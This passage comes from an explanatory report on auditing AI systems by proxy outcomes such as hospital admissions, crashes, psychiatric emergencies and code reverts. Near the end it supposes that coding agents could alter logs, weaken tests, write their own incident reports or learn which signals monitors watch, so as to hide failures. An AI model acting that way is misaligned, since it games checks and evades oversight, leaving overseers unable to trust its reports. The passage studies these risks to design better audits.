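The outcome was all emergency department visits and hospitalisations, not just those for ambulatory care-sensitive conditions (ACSCs). In the clinics that switched, patients had 92.4 fewer per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected, a difference of 49%. Hospitalisations alone were 15.6 below the expected 28.1, a difference of 56%.

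These effects look too large for a change in ranking. Only 2,845 of the 9,266 patients completed any contact with the care team. Sheth and colleagues estimate that, without the new ranking, these patients would have had about 357 visits per 1,000 member-months. They would therefore account for roughly 110 of the 187.5 visits across the whole group. To lower the total by 92.4 through these patients alone, the new ranking would have had to prevent 84% of their visits, but the measured fall was 58%. Uncertainty in the estimates could explain some of this gap, and messages or calls may have helped a few people who never completed a contact.

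The health system and Waymark chose which clinics switched partly by which were ready and had enough past data for the new model, rather than at random, so something else may also have changed in those clinics. However, the two groups had almost identical visit rates before the switch, and no difference appeared among lower-risk patients whom the service did not contact. Any other cause would therefore have to affect mainly high-risk patients. The design is still a useful model for an audit because it changes the algorithm while keeping the care the same. Randomly assigning more clinics would make it much more convincing.

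### A staged launch in Los Angeles

*Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions*, a 2024 study from UCLA Health, evaluated a programme at the university health system in Los Angeles. A machine-learning model used 144 variables to predict hospital use, and nurses, social workers and coordinators contacted the patients it identified. The health system divided 48 clinics into four cohorts that started the programme at different times, in a stepped-wedge design. The main analysis included 3,007 high-risk patients, identified in the same way in clinics that had started and clinics that had not. Patients in clinics that had not started were the control group, and they could not leave it by agreeing to take part.

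Potentially preventable admissions dropped by 27% relative to the control clinics (95% interval 6% to 44%). All admissions dropped by 19% and all emergency department visits by 15%, but neither change was statistically significant.

"Preventable" had an unusually broad meaning here. It covered all admissions unrelated to injury or childbirth, and it included injury and childbirth admissions too if the patient had at least two admissions within a year. Cancer surgery would therefore count, although it is on none of the usual ACSC lists. The 27% is not directly comparable with Waymark's 48.3% because the two studies measured different things.

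Four cohorts also provide few independent comparisons, however many patients they contain. The third cohort started in January 2020, just before the Covid-19 pandemic disrupted hospital use. Control clinics in the same region reduce this problem, but the pandemic may have affected some areas more than others. As in Wales, the software was introduced alongside new work by staff, so the study measures their combined effect. UCLA had staff whose job was to act on the list, which the Welsh practices mostly lacked.

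### Maryland's avoidable-hospitalisation score

Maryland has a tool that predicts almost exactly the outcome an auditor would count. The tool, described in *Maryland Primary Care Program (MDPCP) Pre-AH Risk Score Specifications and Codebook* (Henderson and Stockwell, 2020), is a risk score from the Hilltop Institute, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It ranks each practice's Medicare patients by their risk of an avoidable hospitalisation or emergency department visit in the near future. The model uses diagnoses, prescriptions, past care and neighbourhood data, and practices also see the main reasons for each patient's risk.

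The score predicts avoidable events well. The 10% of patients with the highest scores account for 45% to 50% of avoidable events in the following month. The top 10% by Medicare's own risk score, which predicts spending, account for about 30%.

Henderson and Stockwell recommend that practices contact the highest-scoring patients first because they expect those patients to benefit most. Waymark's comparison of rankings casts doubt on this, as does research that Henderson and Stockwell themselves cite, which found that proactive care reduced avoidable hospitalisations among high-risk people on Medicaid but not among those on Medicare.

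The outcome evidence covers the whole Maryland Primary Care Program, which also gives practices money and other support. In *Maryland Primary Care Program Performance Evaluation (2019–2022)*, Goetschius, Gill and colleagues (2024) compared patients in participating practices with similar patients elsewhere in Maryland, before and after the practices joined. The Hilltop Institute also produced this evaluation. According to the report, the evaluation team worked separately from the institute's work on the risk tools, but M. Henderson co-wrote both the evaluation and the score's specifications.

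The share of patients with an avoidable hospital event in a given quarter fell by 1.96%, with a 95% interval from a 5.22% fall to a 1.96% rise. The share with any inpatient stay fell by 7.18% (5.03% to 9.10%), and the share with any emergency department visit fell by 1.70%. The data covered 5.6 million patient-quarters (1.4 million person-years) in the programme, so the analysis was unlikely to miss a large effect on avoidable events.

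This result is the opposite of what one would expect. A programme that successfully directs care towards people at risk of avoidable events should reduce those events by more than other hospital use. One possible explanation is that avoidable events in the score include emergency department visits, which hardly changed. If the evaluation used the same definition, those visits could have masked a fall in avoidable inpatient stays. An auditor would want avoidable visits and inpatient stays reported separately.

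The evaluation cannot show whether the score itself helped. The programme started in January 2019 and participating practices could use the score from that October, so Goetschius and colleagues compared practices that had both the score and the extra support with practices outside the programme. Maryland could have tested the score separately by giving it to a random half of participating practices for the first year. Hilltop Institute's *The Hilltop Pre-AH Model* (2026) describes a score that practices still receive every month.

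### Chatbots and triage tools

Studies of tools that talk to patients have mostly measured outcomes other than admissions. Basu and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped more than 3,000 primary care patients to obtain genetic services for hereditary cancer, and did about as well as the usual approach on uptake. They also describe an AI agent that contacted patients in several languages about bowel cancer screening and achieved higher engagement among Spanish speakers than conventional teams did.

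Those are sensible measures for such tools. Cancer is not on the usual ACSC lists, and a missed test might not put anybody in hospital for years. An unchanged avoidable-hospitalisation rate would be almost no evidence of whether either system worked.

Admissions would be more informative for AI triage, where a wrong answer can put someone in hospital within days. But the review that Alamoudi and colleagues discuss found no study of AI triage with data on real patients in routine general practice. Comparing the AI's answers with clinicians' on written cases can reveal some dangerous advice before launch, but it cannot show whether patients follow the advice, whether a receptionist overrules it, or whether the queue for appointments gets longer.

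The table compares the evaluations that did count hospital use.

| System | Design | Outcome | Result | What hospital data revealed that other data did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Wales | Stepped-wedge trial in 32 practices | All emergency admissions | Reported rise of 1%, or about 3% on the ordinary scale | A reasonably accurate score, with paid reviews, brought no large fall in admissions |
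| Waymark's care programme | Engaged patients matched with patients who did not engage | Avoidable hospitalisations | 48.3% fewer | Engaged patients used hospitals less, but possibly because of who chose to engage |
| Waymark's two rankings | Non-randomised comparison with the same care service | All emergency visits and hospitalisations | 49% fewer with the benefit ranking | Patients with the highest predicted risk may not be the best ones to contact first |
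| UCLA's risk model and care team | Stepped-wedge study with four cohorts of clinics | Admissions other than for injury or childbirth, with some exceptions | 27% drop | The model and care team together may have prevented admissions, which prediction accuracy could not show |
| Maryland's programme, including its risk score | Matched comparison before and after practices joined | Avoidable hospital events | 1.96% fall, not statistically significant | Good prediction of avoidable events did not lead to a clear fall in them |

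## Checking the rate against individual cases

A rise in avoidable hospitalisations can be a sign that something is wrong, and a good comparison group can link the rise to the AI system. To find out which patients the system harmed and what mistakes it made, the auditor has to ask clinicians to examine individual admissions. This is a preventability review with a narrower question than usual. DaPPHne's panels counted failures anywhere in the health service, but these reviewers have to judge whether the system's output contributed to the admission.

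### Linking admissions to the system's logs

The auditor lists every admission for the chosen conditions in the exposed population, then looks for each patient in the system's log. The search should cover the time window for that condition, about a month for a triage tool. For each match, the auditor needs the patient's own words, the system's answer, the model version and a record of what staff did next. For the woman with heart failure, this would link the "routine" request to the ambulance nine days later.

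Such linkage can work on a large scale. Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19*, followed 40,261 adults who phoned NHS 111, England's urgent-care advice line, in spring 2020. Call handlers there use decision-support software to choose their advice. The researchers used NHS numbers, which were missing from fewer than 2% of call records, to link these callers to their hospital and death records.

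The auditor can then flag suspicious admissions, such as those of patients the tool had told to wait. Repeated contact is another warning sign. Marincowitz and colleagues found that, among callers who later died or needed organ support, those who contacted the service three or more times had four times the odds of having first received non-urgent advice.

Some admitted patients will have no log entry because they abandoned the form or never used the tool. Reviewers have no output to assess in these cases, so only the rate can reveal any harm the tool did to these patients.

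### What the reviewers should see

A decision looks worse to people who know that it ended badly. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* describes a 2023 experiment in which 62 Dutch GP supervisors marked trainees' diagnostic decisions out of 10. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence. The average mark was 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. Reviewers' opinions of AI could bias them too, so at first they should know neither the outcome nor whether the advice came from software. One way to arrange this is as follows:

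1. An administrator draws a random sample of admissions, then adds similar patients who stayed out of hospital and patients from practices without the system.
2. The administrator cuts off each record at the moment of the advice and puts all advice into one standard format, because an AI system's wording could give it away.
3. Two clinicians separately judge whether the advice was acceptable, given the information available at the time.
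4. They then see the rest of the record and judge whether better advice would probably have prevented the admission.
5. After they have recorded their answers, the administrator reveals which advice came from the AI system.

Separating the third and fourth steps helps because reviewers agree more on some questions than on others. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* reports good agreement on whether care had harmed a patient but only fair agreement on whether the harm was preventable.

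Reviewers need to include patients who stayed out of hospital to estimate how many admissions wrong advice caused. Suppose the advice was wrong for 30 of 100 admitted patients and for 25 of 100 equally ill patients who avoided admission. The odds of wrong advice are then only 1.29 times as high among the admitted patients. The share of admissions due to wrong advice is 0.30 × (1 − 1/1.29) ≈ 0.07, so wrong advice caused about 7 of the 100 admissions, not all 30 in which it was given.

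### From 100 reviews to an estimate for 520 admissions

In the earlier example, an AI system covered 50,000 adults who had 520 avoidable hospitalisations in a year. Suppose the auditor uses the logs to flag 100 of these as suspicious, and reviewers examine 50 flagged and 50 unflagged cases, chosen at random within each group.

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 100 | 420 |
| Cases reviewed | 50 | 50 |
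| Chance of review | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 | 50 ÷ 420 ≈ 0.119 |
| Weight (1 ÷ chance of review) | 2 | 8.4 |
| Cases attributable to the system | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 8.4 |
| Standard error | 4.0 | 7.9 |

It is tempting to pool the reviews. Reviewers attributed 11 of 100 cases to the system, and 11% of 520 is 57. But flagged cases make up half of the sample and only 19% of the admissions, so pooling exaggerates the problem. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by letting each reviewed case stand for as many admissions as its chance of selection implies:

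estimated total = 10 × 2 + 1 × 8.4 = 28.4.

Reviewing only flagged cases would have given an estimate of 20, because that method assumes the flags catch every avoidable admission. The weighting works only if every admission had some chance of review and the auditor recorded that chance, so it fails if reviewers pick the 50 most alarming flagged cases.

For a group of *N* admissions, of which reviewers examine *n* and attribute a share *p* to the system, the standard error is

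*N* × √[(1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* − 1)].

The combined standard error is √(4.0² + 7.9²) ≈ 8.9, and almost four fifths of the variance comes from the unflagged group, where reviewers found only one case. The estimate would have been 20 if they had cleared that case and 37 if they had found one more.

The usual 95% interval, 28.4 ± 1.96 × 8.9, runs from 11 to 46, but this formula is unreliable when it rests on one finding. An exact calculation shows that the 420 unflagged admissions could include from 1 to 42 attributable ones. Combining this with a similar range for the flagged group gives an overall interval of roughly 18 to 63.

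If the auditor can review 50 more cases, unflagged ones are the better choice. Reviewing 50 more of them would reduce the combined standard error from 8.9 to about 6.6, if the share of attributable cases stayed the same, while reviewing the remaining flagged cases would reduce it to 7.9.

There were 520 admissions, 40 more than expected, so the reviewers' estimate that the system caused 28 is compatible with it having caused most of the excess. If the excess had been 200, the auditor would need to look for another cause. The estimate and the excess need not match, however, because reviewers count only the admissions the system caused, while the rate also reflects those it prevented. A system that caused 28 admissions and prevented 60 would lower the rate.

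### How far to trust the reviewers

Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, asked physicians in Ottawa to rate how preventable 480 hospital deaths had been, on a scale from 0 to 100. Four physicians rated each death. The reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of its variation that reflects real differences between cases, was only 0.14. The paper reports a reliability of 0.68 for the average of four ratings.

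These two figures do not fit together under the standard formula for averaging *k* ratings:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

With *r* = 0.14, four reviewers should reach a reliability of only 0.39. For four to reach 0.68, a single reviewer would need a reliability of about 0.35. Reaching 0.8, a common target for judging an individual case, would take 25 reviewers if *r* is 0.14 and 8 if it is 0.35. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, found single-review reliabilities of 0.27 and 0.23, and calculated that about 12 reviews per case would be necessary.

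A panel of two or three clinicians should not give a final verdict on whether the system harmed a particular patient, because a reliable verdict would take 12 clinicians, which no audit can afford. An estimate for the whole system needs fewer reviewers per case because errors partly average out across cases. With two reviewers per case, the auditor can also measure how much they disagree.

Some errors remain after averaging. When attributable cases are rare, a few false alarms can make up most of the count. In the Ottawa study's statistical model, a single reviewer correctly identified 99.4% of the deaths that were not preventable. At that rate, a reviewer would have a 26% chance of wrongly attributing at least one of 50 cases to the system when it caused none of them, and the worked example has only one case attributed to the system. The same reviewer would detect only 25% of the possibly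 preventable deaths, so the true total could also be much higher.

Structured questions may help reviewers. In *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, Al-Mutairi, Meyer and colleagues (2016) tested a form with 11 questions, such as whether the clinician had ignored alarm symptoms, followed by an overall verdict. One reviewer using it found 71% of the errors that an earlier panel had identified, and cleared 90% of the records that the panel had cleared. That is accurate enough to find cases worth a closer look. But if reviewers wrongly blamed the system in 10% of the unflagged cases, weighting would count those mistakes as 42 admissions.

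A second opinion on every case judged avoidable would reduce false alarms. In *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, reviewers with no previous connection to the hospitals discussed with an expert every death that seemed at all avoidable. But checking only the cases judged avoidable pushes the total down, because nobody looks for the ones that reviewers missed. An auditor should also get a second opinion on some of the cases judged unavoidable.

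Manaseki-Holland and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that such ratings can at best rank cases by quality of care and nobody should use them to count preventable deaths. Reviewers rated the death as probably or definitely preventable in about 9% of the British reviews, but this fell to less than 1% of deaths after the researchers adjusted for disagreement between reviewers. By that standard, 28 is too precise a claim about the AI system. The auditor can partly answer this objection by having the same blinded reviewers assess admissions from practices without the system. If they blame the advice equally often there, the system is probably no worse than the receptionists it replaced.

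### Choosing between systems with a biased proxy

A health service may also want to know which of two AI systems is safer. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* that a proxy alone may not settle this, however much data there is. They study companies that choose between customer-service systems using cheap scores from a language model and occasional checks by human experts, but their proof covers any proxy whose bias can differ between the systems.

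Suppose that practices with tool A have 100 admissions per 10,000 people and practices with tool B have 90. B may be safer, if admissions reflect harm equally well for both tools, or A may be safer, because B keeps some seriously ill people at home. The admissions data would be the same in both cases. Choosing B is wrong in the second case, choosing A is wrong in the first, and tossing a coin is wrong half the time in both. Any rule based only on admissions therefore has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in at least one of the two cases.

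This is a worst-case result. If the auditor has good reason to think the bias is the same for both systems, perhaps because they are two versions of one tool with the same urgency thresholds, the bias cancels out of the comparison. Otherwise someone has to check individual cases.

Ao and colleagues also prove that checking cases selectively and simply averaging the results can give the wrong answer even with unlimited checks, for the same reason that pooling gave 57. Their remedy is to use the proxy for everyone and estimate its error from the checked cases. If *F* is the proxy, *Y* the verified outcome and *π* the chance of a check, the estimate for each system is

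average of *F* + average of (*Y* − *F*) ÷ *π*,

where the second term counts as zero for unchecked cases, but both averages cover everyone. In a health audit, *F* could be 1 for people admitted to hospital and *Y* could be 1 for people whom the system harmed. Someone who came to harm at home has *F* = 0 and *Y* = 1. The method can correct for such people only if they had some chance of review, so a sample of admissions is not enough.

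In simulations where the bias differed between systems, choosing by the proxy alone never found the best one. With real customer-support messages, the corrected method picked the best of three systems in all 40 trials while checking about 10% of cases. With six chatbots, it found the best in only 32% of trials because the leading ones performed similarly. Competing medical products may well perform similarly too. Ao and colleagues treat human judgements as the truth, which is hard to defend when a single reviewer's reliability may be as low as 0.14.

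### Harm that never becomes an admission

Of the NHS 111 callers in the Marincowitz study, 1,200 died or needed organ support within 30 days, but only 840 of them were admitted to hospital. A review of admissions would therefore have missed 30% of them. Some of the other 360 may have been dying already and preferred to stay at home, but an auditor can't assume this without examining their cases.

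To find such people, the auditor has to start from the system's outputs and follow patients forwards to death records. Of the 24,335 callers whom NHS 111 advised to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment, 310 (1.3%) died or needed organ support, few enough for clinicians to review every case. Covid-19 can worsen suddenly after reasonable advice, so this percentage is not an error rate. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* used the same approach for ambulance calls and found that 70 of 2,000 callers who received no emergency response died or needed organ support.

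Tracking deaths still misses people who survived at home with lasting damage. The auditor can find some of them through later GP visits, or by contacting a random sample of people who received the tool's advice to wait.

### Case review, incident reports and test cases

If each reading takes 45 minutes, two clinicians need 150 hours in total to review the 100 cases in the example. They spend 7.5 hours for each attributable case they find among the flagged admissions, and 75 hours to find the one among the rest. Better flags can reduce the time spent per case found. In *Machine Learning to Enhance Electronic Detection of Diagnostic Errors*, reviewers confirmed a missed diagnosis in 39 of 82 flagged records of patients with dizziness. A machine-learning filter would have cut the 82 records to 39, of which 36 contained a missed diagnosis. It would also have discarded the other three missed diagnoses,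 so an auditor would still need to sample the records it rejected.

Incident reports take an auditor almost no work to collect because staff have already written them, but they miss most harm. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, checked whether 498 harmful events that reviewers had found in the records of 14 Dutch hospitals also appeared in those hospitals' complaints, legal claims or incident reports. Only 18 (3.6%) did.

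American hospitals did better in a recent investigation by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which also counted events that hospitals had picked up through other surveillance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals missed 49% of 266 events, and it was unclear whether they had captured another 16%. For 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. These patients were all in hospital, where staff could see them, so reports are likely to miss even more when a patient gets worse at home after using an app.

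An auditor can get results much faster by submitting test cases to the live system as if they came from patients. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, with 60 cases written by clinicians. They varied the circumstances of each case in 16 ways and obtained 960 responses. Three physicians independently set the correct urgency for each case beforehand. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that the tool treated 65% of the non-urgent cases as too urgent and 52% of the emergencies as not urgent enough. The physicians had to make only 180 judgements, and an auditor could repeat the test on every new version within a day.

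The 52% does not mean that the tool fails half of its users in an emergency, because real patients describe their symptoms differently. The result also depends on which cases the testers think of. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) describes a way to aim tests at situations that a new system will often face but that existing logs rarely contain. The paper tests this method on simulations and driving data, not in medicine.

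An auditor also learns less from tests if the answers aren't genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that more queries helped more than deeper access to a model when measuring differences between groups. But access to the model's internal workings was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the answer to one query as the answer to another. An auditor without that access can submit test cases through the ordinary patient form, as long as the practice knows how to cancel any resulting appointments.

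Case review can suggest tests that nobody had thought of. If reviewers find that the triage tool failed to account for a patient's need for extra pillows, the auditor can write 50 variations of that request, submit them to the current version of the tool, and search the logs for other patients who described the same symptom and are still waiting.

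## Choosing equivalent measures for AI systems outside health care

Hospitals began counting admissions for reasons other than auditing software, and other organisations keep similar records for their own purposes. Police record road crashes, insurers record claims and software companies record outages. Any of these could serve as a proxy outcome for an AI system, but seven questions from the hospital case are worth asking first.

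1. Does someone independent of the developer record it? If not, a fault in the system can also corrupt the evidence of the fault. The UK Post Office's Horizon accounting software, in use from 1999, reported discrepancies in branch accounts. As Bajaj (2026) recounts in *Evaluation Blindness*, the Post Office's checks treated Horizon's output as the truth, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran branches.
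2. Can the system's failures plausibly cause it? If not, an unchanged rate is no comfort, as with admissions and cancer-screening chatbots.
3. Is it common enough to analyse? If not, chance can hide serious harm. In the earlier hospital example, detecting a badly defective tool took 844,000 person-years per group.
4. Does it appear soon enough to act on? If not, the audit describes a version that nobody uses any more.
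5. Can the auditor identify the people exposed? If not, there is no denominator, which is one problem with the FDA's incident reports.
6. Is there a comparison outcome, which other causes affect but the system does not? If not, the auditor may mistake a bad winter for a bad model.
7. Is the record out of the system's reach? Even an independent record can fail here, as when hospital clerks code from notes that an AI scribe drafted.

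More data can help when the outcome is rare, but not when the system's failures do not cause that outcome or when the system influences what people record.

### Driverless cars

Injury crashes are a good measure on most of these questions. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,023. There were 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, about 3 instead of 58.

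Crashes of self-driving cars are much closer to a direct count of failures than hospital admissions are. A triage tool's wrong answer affects the admission rate only after a long chain of events, including someone's decision to admit the patient. A driving error usually causes a crash within seconds or not at all. The car's sensors record the moments before the impact, and the denominator is the number of miles driven.

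A crash involving a driverless car isn't necessarily the software's failure. *Rise of the machines* (2026), a study for the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It found 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, who wrote the study, judged the Waymo to be the main contributor to five of these and possibly to another five. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, another driver hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit someone else twice. An auditor could count only the crashes for which the Waymo was to blame, but would then have to judge blame in the same way for the 900,000 human drivers in the comparison.

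The records are only partly independent. Waymo files the crash reports itself, under a federal order that the regulator can enforce. Other drivers, passengers and police often see a crash, so a serious one is hard to hide. The mileage data are weaker, because no national rule requires companies to report them. Teoh and colleagues could calculate rates only for Waymo, since its competitors publish little or no mileage data.

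Insurance claims are a separate check, because the people who file them want money and have no reason to protect the developer. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These are liability claims, so each one means that somebody blamed the insured driver or robotaxi. They are therefore a closer measure of failures than a count of every crash involving the car.

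The expected rate matters as much here as it did for hospitals. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The years differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the methods. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and assumes that 32% of injury crashes never reach police records. Teoh and colleagues use uncorrected police records for the whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than the human rate by the first method and 76% fewer by the second, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size. Removing the correction for unreported crashes would by itself lower Waymo's overall reduction from 82% to about 74%.

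The injury rate can also fall without better driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS study, 31 had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. A useful comparison would be how often other drivers hit a legally parked Waymo, which would show whether the streets themselves were becoming more dangerous. The company leaves these collisions out of its analysis.

These data work well for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, but poorly for comparing one software version with the next. MIT researcher Bryan Reimer notes in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the cars and their software keep changing, so today's Waymo may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting a version with 50% more injury crashes than its predecessor would take about 117 million miles on each version, and detecting one with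 10% more would take about 2.5 billion. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026.

Injury figures miss some dangerous behaviour. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in response to individual incidents rather than a rate. Sataua reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure six days earlier, and that another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. Similar incidents in May had already led to a pause and corrective action. Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they added nothing to the injury-crash rate. The comparison with human drivers also covers only surface streets.

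### Conversational chatbots

For a chatbot such as ChatGPT, the closest equivalent to an avoidable hospitalisation is a psychiatric emergency. A chatbot could plausibly contribute to one. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that chatbots' false statements and their tendency to agree with users can feed delusions in vulnerable people. They describe this mechanism as provisional.

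Individual cases show why it is hard to confirm that a chatbot made someone ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. In excerpts from his chats, the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. A hospital's admission figures would include none of this. But the diagnosis was a drug-induced episode, so even the chats can't show whether he would have become just as ill without the chatbot.

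According to PsyPost, researchers in Denmark searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have worsened their mental illness. The most common problems were delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

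Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 7 per 10,000, but this is not a rate of harm, because the notes don't reliably show who used a chatbot and the count includes only cases in which staff learned about the chatbot and wrote it down. The number of such notes rose over time. Healthcare in Europe reports that Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus who worked on the study, thinks part of the rise reflects greater awareness among staff, and that the researchers saw only "the tip of the iceberg".

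The Danish figure is therefore closer to the FDA's incident reports than to an admission rate. Public incident databases can distort such findings further. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, covers the whole study in one record and states that chatbot use "has directly led" to worse mental health, although the researchers wrote only of potentially harmful consequences.

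Counting all psychiatric admissions would not depend on staff noticing the chatbot, but it would detect only large effects. Suppose the Danish region, which has about 1.4 million residents, has 2,800 psychiatric admissions a year, a number that would vary by about 53 through chance alone. If all 38 patients had been extra admissions in a single year, the 1.4% rise would have been too small to distinguish from chance. An extra 380 admissions would stand out clearly, although the auditor would still have to rule out other causes.

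Developers have data that hospitals lack. According to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users expressed suicidal thoughts to it each week, which is about a million people given the review's figure of 700 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that around 560,000 users a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

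These estimates measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. The estimates could rise because the chatbot makes people ill, because ill people find it helpful, or because OpenAI has changed the software that classifies conversations. Outsiders cannot tell which without access to the conversations.

An auditor most needs the developer to provide the number of users in each region and the model version they had. The developer could release a new model first in randomly chosen regions, while health services count psychiatric emergencies in all regions. Emergencies that a chatbot is unlikely to affect, such as sudden confusion from an infection, could serve as the comparison outcome. The auditor should also count suicides, because a chatbot that persuades suicidal people to go to hospital will raise the number of emergencies while saving lives.

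### Coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software with little supervision. Companies that use them often record outages, security fixes and reverted changes, which are changes that engineers later undo. All three can result from an agent's mistakes, but each has different weaknesses as a measure.

Reverts, in which engineers undo a code change, are common and usually happen quickly. If engineers revert 2% of changes from an agent's current version, the sample-size formula gives about 14,000 changes per version to detect a rise to 2.5%. A large company might produce that many in weeks. However, the revert rate misses faulty changes that engineers repair with another change instead of undoing them. An agent that makes these repairs itself can lower its revert rate without writing better code.

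Outages are harder to hide because customers notice them and outside services can record them, but they are much rarer. If 1 change in 10,000 causes an outage, detecting a rise to 1.5 in 10,000 would take about 784,000 changes per version.

Security fixes often leave a public record, but a flaw may go unnoticed for years. The number of recorded fixes also rises when people search harder, so an agent that is good at finding old flaws could make a company's software look less secure while making it safer.

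The choice of denominator can change the conclusion. Suppose a team used to make 1,000 changes a week and revert 20 of them. With an agent it makes 3,000 and reverts 45. The revert rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the team's users now encounter more than twice as many bad changes. An auditor should report both the rate and the count. The auditor also needs to know which changes the agent wrote, which is often unclear when engineers submit the agent's work under their own names. Comparing an agent's changes with those of human engineers is unfair if the agent gets the easier tasks, so it is better to assign tasks at random.

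Some faults cause no outage and give nobody a reason to revert anything. Bajaj describes a one-line error in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. Training appeared to go normally while the calculation was wrong, and a contributor noticed the error only when comparing the code with another model's published specification.

The table applies the seven questions to all three kinds of system.

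| | Driverless cars: injury crashes and insurance claims | Chatbots: psychiatric emergencies | Coding agents: reverts, outages and security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent record | Partly: the operator reports crashes, but police and insurers keep their own records | Yes: hospitals | Outages, if outsiders monitor them |
| Plausible cause | Yes | Yes, though the mechanism is uncertain | Yes |
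| Common enough | Injuries yes, deaths not yet | Only for large effects | Reverts yes, outages only across very large numbers of changes |
| Soon enough | Yes | Probably within days to months | Security flaws may take years |
| Exposure known | For Waymo, which publishes its mileage | Only with the developer's data | Only if each change has a label showing who or what wrote it |
| Comparison outcome | Collisions with parked robotaxis | Emergencies unrelated to chatbot use | Outages from hardware or power failures |
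| Record out of the system's reach | Mostly: crashes leave damage and witnesses | Partly: the chatbot may influence who seeks help | Often not: the agent may write the repair and the incident report |

### Where the method stops

Proxy monitoring works only for failures that happen often enough to count. Even road deaths are rare by this standard. At the human rate in the IIHS study, Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles would have produced about 1.1 fatal crashes, so by chance there would be none about a third of the time. A catastrophe that has never happened has no rate to compare with. By the same calculation as for a clean sample of consultations, ten years without one are compatible with a risk as high as 26% a year. Even that limit assumes that the risk stays constant, which may not hold if a system becomes more capable or gains access to more dangerous equipment. Near misses can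 help if they are shown to have the same causes as the catastrophe.

Even frequent failures may leave no trace if they are concealed. Sometimes the developer conceals them. A Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and Cruise later admitted that it had left the dragging out of a report to the federal regulator. An injured pedestrian is hard to hide for long, but a coding agent that alters the logs or weakens the test that would have exposed its mistake may leave no such evidence.

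Bajaj distinguishes between failures that no available signal could reveal and failures that a known monitor would have caught if anyone had installed it. Companies can fix the second kind by installing the monitor, but for the first they need other evidence, such as a person checking the work against a specification. A system that hides its failures could turn the second kind into the first by learning which signals people watch.

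Harm can also be spread too thinly to show up in event rates. Suppose a chatbot used by 100 million people raises their risk of a psychiatric admission from 20 to 20.2 per 10,000 a year. That would cause 2,000 extra admissions a year, but detecting the 1% rise would take about 79 million person-years in each group being compared. A slightly different mix of patients or a change in admission policy could easily produce a rise of the same size. If the chatbot makes everybody a little lonelier or more credulous, there may be no event to record, and only surveys or experiments could reveal the harm.

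If an AI system fully replaces people at a task, the auditor loses the comparison group. Waymo's analysis depends on people still driving on the same streets. If agents write all of a company's code, the auditor can compare their work only with other agents' work or with past work, unless the company randomly assigns some tasks to human engineers.

### Whether to monitor anyway

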